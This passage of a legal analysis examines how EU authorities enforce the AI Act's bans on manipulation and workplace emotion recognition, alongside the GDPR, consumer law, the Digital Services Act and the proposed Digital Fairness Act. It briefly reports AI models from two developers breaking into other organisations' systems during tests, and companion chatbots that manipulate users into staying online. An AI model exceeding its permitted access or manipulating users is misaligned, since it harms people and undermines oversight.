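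Italy's warning to an AI startup about its Slack stress-detection plug-in rests only on the GDPR and Italian data protection law, which bars employers from collecting information about their staff's emotional lives. The authority that issued the warning mentions the AI Act's emotion recognition ban in its reasoning, as further support for keeping such information from employers. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) overstates the AI Act's role by presenting the case as one of the first to enforce the GDPR and the AI Act together.

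The Italian authority's reading of the ban also differs from the Commission's. The Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, but Myndoor analyses words. The Italian authority does not discuss this limit. It also welcomed a design in which only the employee sees the result, although the ban has no exception for private use at work. If Myndoor had analysed employees' voices, it would have needed a medical or safety reason even without reports to employers. The authority's approach fits the ban's purpose of limiting employers' power, but it is hard to derive from the wording.

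The Dutch foundation SOMI brought collective actions in Germany against TikTok and X, and Leaders League's *TikTok and X are facing groundbreaking German class actions* links the claims about TikTok's addictive design to the manipulation ban. Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany*, a press release by SOMI's lawyers, puts the compensation sought from TikTok at EUR 500 to 2,000 for each of about 20 million German users, or EUR 10 billion to 40 billion if every user received it. The search found no judgment in the TikTok case.

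A ruling in a case against X suggests that such claims will be difficult. MTR Legal's *Class action against "X" for data protection violations not admissible* reports that Berlin's highest regional court dismissed an association's action on 4 May 2026. The association was probably SOMI. According to Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), the court found that users' claims for non-material damage under the GDPR were not similar enough to combine. The association can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

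Claims about manipulation may be even less similar to one another, because each user would have to show that the platform changed their own decisions and harmed them. Suing only to stop the practice would avoid much of this problem. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to base collective actions on the AI Act under the EU's directive on such actions, so more cases may follow.

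The AI Office has started to use its new powers, but not to enforce the two bans. In August 2026 it sent developers of general-purpose models its first requests for information, which concerned safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to more than thirty companies.

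The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again in October, after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based on a Bloomberg story. The investigations would concern the duties of model developers, and the maximum fine for breaching those is 3% of turnover.

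UC Today also wrote that people were filing complaints about emotion recognition at work and that a first major case was expected in 2026. It named no complainant, company or authority, so its account is weak evidence that any authority is investigating.

### Why are there no known fines?

The simplest explanation is that authorities have had too little time. By early December 2026 they had held their full powers for four months, which is as long as the AI Office may take just to answer a national authority's request. The European Commission reports that when it consulted member states on the bans in May 2025, they said they lacked practical experience and concrete cases. That was before enforcement began, so their answers are little evidence of what has happened since.

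The manipulation ban's high threshold is probably also a factor. The European Commission examined press-based reports of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, though many happened outside Europe and the summaries were often too short to classify. It believes that the ban, or the related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, may already cover the most harmful self-help chatbots and the worst uses of addictive design, and gives this as one reason for not yet proposing new rules on them. That reasoning would be more convincing if an authority had applied either ban to such a product.

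The ban on emotion recognition does not require harm, so a high threshold cannot explain the lack of fines. The main obstacle to enforcement is probably that nobody outside the company sees the software. Employees may not know that it analyses their voices, and those who do know may be afraid to complain under their own names. Labour inspectors could ask about such software during ordinary visits, but only if their country has given them the task and trained them for it.

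Enforcement also depends on resources, though the evidence is indirect. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office recover the full cost of a case from a company that broke the rules. This helps with expensive investigations, but the AI Office must still pay its experts before it knows whether it will win.

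The bans may also have deterred companies without any fines. This is hard to measure, because there is no enforcement case when a supplier quietly removes a feature or an employer decides not to buy one. For example, by December 2025 Myndoor had changed its system to stop collecting users' identities, but this came after an inspection under data protection law. It had also stopped producing reports for its one client, but this happened automatically because too few employees were using the add-on. Neither change is good evidence that the emotion recognition ban deterred anyone.

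Better evidence should come from the authorities, which the Act requires to report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices they have come across and the measures they have taken. Member states must also report their fines. If the Commission published these figures by country, along with the number of complaints and inspections behind them, readers could tell whether authorities had looked for breaches and found none or had not yet started looking.

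## Which other rules cover what the bans leave out?

Suppose an electronics chain offers customers a voice assistant in its app and on screens in its shops. The assistant infers from the sound of a customer's voice whether they are excited, bored or sad, and recommends more expensive headphones to those who sound excited. The emotion recognition ban protects only people at work or in education, so the chain may analyse its customers' voices without breaching the ban, as long as the assistant does not also analyse the sales staff.

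### What the AI Act requires of the shop

The assistant infers emotions from biometric data, and Annex III of the Act lists such systems as high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not this one, because it profiles people. From 2 December 2027, the provider will have to manage the assistant's risks, document its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The chain will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the assistant and keep its logs. None of these duties forbids the chain from timing its offers by mood. A music service that uses emotion recognition to match songs to listeners' moods will have much the same duties, although the Guidelines consider it unlikely to do significant harm.

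Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has also required deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's separate guidelines for this article, explains that people must receive the notice by the time they are first exposed to the system. A shop could put up a sign, and an app could show a pop-up. According to the legal news site National Law Review, a reference buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

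Article 50(3) does not expressly require the chain to explain what it does with the results. A sign reading "This assistant recognises emotions" might comply, but few customers would guess from it that their mood determines what the assistant offers them. If the assistant inferred moods only from customers' words, it would not count as an emotion recognition system, so neither the high-risk duties nor the duty to notify customers would apply.

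The manipulation ban could apply if the chain keeps the analysis secret and customers suffer significant harm. The Guidelines call it manipulation when a company secretly reads customers' emotions to sell them more expensive products, but spending an extra EUR 40 on headphones is not significant harm. A lender could breach the ban with the same software if it waited until callers sounded desperate before offering them a ruinous loan. For ordinary shopping, customers have to rely on other laws.

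### What each of the other laws adds

The Guidelines state that the manipulation ban complements other EU laws, and that authorities can enforce the ban and those laws against the same practice. The five laws below the ban in this table have lower thresholds, and none requires significant harm.

| Law | Whom it protects | What an authority must show | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation ban | Anyone | A prohibited technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Market surveillance authorities, AI Office |
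| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers | An unfair practice likely to distort the average consumer's decision | Consumer authorities, courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Users of online platforms, including businesses | An interface that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs free decisions | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest platforms |
| GDPR | Anyone whose personal data an organisation processes | Unlawful, unfair or opaque processing | Data protection authorities |
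| Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 9 | Viewers | An advert that uses subliminal techniques | Media regulators |
| Platform work directive | People who work through digital labour platforms | Automated processing of data on their emotional or psychological state | Data protection authorities |

**Consumer law** fits the electronics chain best. A consumer authority could argue that the chain misleads customers by concealing the emotion analysis, or that exploiting their moods violates professional diligence. It would not have to prove that anyone lost much money, but it would have to show that the practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. There is hardly any experimental evidence on whether adapting to emotions makes influence stronger. Under the directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement is also a sign of aggressive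 selling. That could cover bereavement, but not excitement about new headphones.

**Article 25 of the Digital Services Act** adds little in this case. It applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish content or offers from their users, so it does not cover a chain that sells its own goods in its own app. Even on a marketplace, it does not cover practices that fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. It is more useful to people consumer law does not protect, such as a small trader tricked by a marketplace's interface into buying advertising.

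**Data protection law** applies whether the assistant analyses voices or words, because the GDPR covers all personal data. The chain needs a legal basis, such as customers' consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. It must also tell customers why it analyses their data, which goes further than the notice the AI Act requires. If customers object to the use of their data for direct marketing, the chain must stop using it for that purpose. These rules could make the business model impractical, since few customers would agree to an assistant that targets them in weak moments.

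**The ban on subliminal advertising** in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive is older than the AI Act and applies whether or not AI is used. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, links it to the Commission's example of text that flashes past too quickly for viewers to notice. A broadcaster that showed an advert containing such text would breach Article 9 even if nobody bought anything. But a visible advert that appears when a viewer looks sad is not subliminal in the usual sense, so Article 9 would probably not cover it.

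**The platform work directive** of 2024 protects drivers, couriers and others who find work through an app, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on these workers' emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's emotion recognition ban as the Commission reads it, this rule is not limited to biometric data and has no exception for medical or safety reasons. A delivery platform therefore cannot use such systems to infer a courier's frustration from chat messages, while an ordinary employer could do the same to its office staff without breaching the AI Act.

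### The fine on a Hungarian bank

The best-known decision on emotion recognition is the one the Hungarian data protection authority made on 8 February 2022 in its case against Budapest Bank. According to the authority's summary, reproduced on the European Data Protection Board's website as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated the callers' emotional state and ranked them by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees then decided whom to call back. The bank told customers nothing about this analysis and gave them no way to object.

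The authority found breaches of the GDPR's rules on legal basis, purpose, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and fined it HUF 250 million, about EUR 650,000. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *What we can learn from the case* that this was Hungary's highest data protection fine at the time. The authority also considered the software poor at predicting emotions. In its view, companies may use AI to assess people's emotions only in rare situations, such as some treatment of patients, where the benefits outweigh the possible negative effects.

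A court seems to have upheld the decision. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports that a court upheld a fine of the same size on a large Hungarian bank for using emotion analysis in customer care. The guide does not name the bank, but these details match the decision.

Budapest Bank wanted to find unhappy customers and learn why they were dissatisfied, which is a more sympathetic purpose than the electronics chain's. The authority still stopped the analysis, and did not have to prove that anyone had suffered a loss. A chain that secretly analysed voices to sell more headphones could expect at least as strict a decision in Hungary. It would have a better case if it asked for consent and let customers switch the analysis off, since secrecy and the lack of any right to object were central to the bank's breach. Authorities in other countries may weigh the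 interests differently.

The bank also used the results to rate its call-centre staff, according to another law firm commentary, CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. If the ratings drew on emotions that the software detected in employees' voices, the emotion recognition ban would now forbid that use without any weighing of interests.

### Replika and the large platforms

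The Italian data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika in February 2023, two years before the manipulation ban applied. It ordered the app's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka EUR 5 million after finding that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no effective age checks when the authority intervened. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

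The case shows how quickly an authority can use data protection law against a companion app, but the main findings would also apply to an app that never manipulated anyone. A company could write a better privacy policy, check its users' ages and still train its chatbot to make lonely adults feel guilty about logging off. An authority could argue that such training violates the GDPR's requirement to process data fairly, but it would then face some of the same questions about what counts as manipulation as it would under the AI Act's ban.

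Enforcement of the Digital Services Act comes closer to manipulation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X EUR 120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark, which suggested to users that X had verified the account. X has challenged the decision in court. In July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act, according to *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks from recommender systems. The Commission can therefore examine a platform's design as a whole, without having to trace one user's depression to one manipulative message. These duties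 don't apply to most companion apps, which are too small.

### What the proposed Digital Fairness Act would change

Consumer law may soon cover more of these practices. On 9 November 2026, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act. Infobae's *Unión Europea quiere que los usuarios puedan apagar la reproducción automática* (2026), which draws on reports by Euronews and Bloomberg, adds that the draft would let users switch off chatbot features that imitate an emotional bond to keep them talking. The Commission proposed the law two days after the leak, with this right still included.

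The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move most of its content into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives enforcement as the main reason for the change. The Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which it can do only under rules that apply directly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal's title is misleading, because the law would also cover unfair practices in physical shops.

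Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is similar, but it applies only to platforms. Article 10 would probably cover a sales chatbot if the final law, like the Digital Services Act, defines an interface to include any software. The authority would not have to prove significant harm or that the manipulation was "purposeful".

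A blacklist would name ten practices that are always unfair. One is falsely claiming that a product is nearly sold out, so authorities could act against a retailer whose chatbot invents shortages. The Commission could add practices to the list without a new law. Breaking any rule in the chapter on digital fairness would also be unfair in itself, so an authority would not need to show that the practice changed the average consumer's decision, which is the hardest condition to prove for manipulation by AI systems.

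The proposal would do less about the electronics chain's use of customers' moods. Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling if they target people the trader knows to be minors or use specially protected data, such as health data, so it would not normally cover adverts based on an adult's excitement. Article 13, on personalised prices, would not apply while the chain changes only the timing of its offers. If the chain also raised prices for excited customers, Article 13 would protect only minors and vulnerable people, and only if the chain knew their situation "with reasonable certainty" and harm was reasonably likely. The chain could try to argue that its software misreads emotions too often to provide that certainty.

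According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits that ban. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, criticises the proposal for leaving most profiling-based advertising and personalised pricing legal for ordinary adults. The criticism is fair on emotion recognition. An authority could still argue under Article 10 that the chain's app manipulates consumers, but an explicit ban would have been much easier to enforce.

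### Would it cover AI chatbots?

Of the proposal's several provisions that cover AI chatbots, the most important for companion apps is the right to switch off addictive features. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, this right would apply to services whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could foreseeably do so. Consumers could disable autoplay, rewards for daily use, notifications unrelated to their own activity, and features that simulate personal relationships.

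The proposal does not define when use becomes compulsive or excessive. National Law Review expects companies' own data to settle this in many cases, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase the time users spend can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen that effect. The same A/B tests could serve as evidence under both the proposal and the manipulation ban, but under the proposal an authority would not have to show that the extra time led to a serious harm such as depression.

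An off switch suits a video app better than a companion app. Someone who disables autoplay can still watch videos, but switching off the simulated relationship removes the reason people use a companion app. Users who already depend on the chatbot are also the least likely to switch that relationship off. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt criticises off switches more generally in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, objecting that one hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility to the user. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them.

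Two less prominent parts of the proposal may help users of companion apps more. The text would confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony and colleagues note. Consumer law could then cover a chatbot that manipulates someone into staying online, even if they buy nothing. The blacklist would also forbid traders from repeatedly urging consumers to reconsider a decision. Authorities might apply this to the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which sent messages begging users not to leave, though the legislators seem to have had cancelled subscriptions in mind.

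Children would get stronger protection from a separate proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. It covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Where the KIDS Act regulates addictive design for minors, the corresponding rules of the Digital Fairness Act would not apply to these chatbots. Minors' companions would therefore have to be safe by design, while adults would have to switch off the relevant features themselves. Roeingh also asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time, which is also a problem for the manipulation ban.

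Shopping assistants that can conclude contracts would have their own rules. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that these would apply to both retailers' own assistants and independent ones. Consumers would choose which purchases need their confirmation. If the assistant's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the assistant would have to disclose this and always ask for confirmation. The confirmation may matter more than the disclosure, since Salvi and colleagues found that labels on sponsored books barely changed what people chose.

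Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both are still proposals. Parliament and the Council have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Infobae reports that the German government would have preferred to amend the existing directives. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, so users of AI companions are unlikely to get the new rights soon.

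### Are the bans mostly symbolic?

Arguably, the two bans add little to these laws. A company that manipulates consumers badly enough to breach the manipulation ban will almost always breach consumer law too, and that breach is easier to prove. On emotion recognition, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that data protection authorities had acted against some of the prohibited practices before the AI Act existed. An authority that wants a quick result will often choose the GDPR, as the Italian authority did with Myndoor's stress detection add-on.

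The argument is stronger for the manipulation ban than for the emotion recognition ban. Under the GDPR, an employer can claim that its interest in monitoring staff outweighs their interests, and the authority has to assess that claim in each case. The emotion recognition ban doesn't allow this weighing outside its medical and safety exception. An employer therefore knows before buying the software whether it is banned, and an employee can object to it however good the employer's paperwork is.

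Because the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, the Future of Privacy Forum asks which law would prevail if a practice banned by the AI Act met one of the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions. The ban would probably still apply, because an exception in the GDPR lifts only the GDPR's own prohibition and does not give a company the right to do something another law forbids.

The manipulation ban has practical value for people who are not acting as consumers. Consumer law does not help a voter deceived by a chatbot about an election, or a patient pressured by a public hospital's chatbot into refusing treatment. The EU's regulation on political advertising restricts how advertisers use personal data to target voters, but it does not prohibit manipulative messages as such. The manipulation ban could apply to both the voter and the patient, though much more easily to the patient.

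Both bans also apply to suppliers. Consumer law governs what traders do to consumers, so it generally does not cover a software company that sells a manipulative sales system to shops. The GDPR applies to organisations that process personal data, and a company that only sells software may never process any. Under the AI Act, an authority can order the supplier to withdraw a prohibited system before the first shop uses it. In practice, prevention depends mainly on deterrence, because nobody has to approve ordinary software before it goes on sale and authorities may hear of a prohibited system only after complaints.

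If a supplier sells the mood-reading assistant to 50 retail chains, a consumer authority may have to build a case against each chain. A single order under the manipulation ban could take the assistant off the market everywhere in the EU, but only if significant harm were reasonably likely, which it is not in the headphone example.
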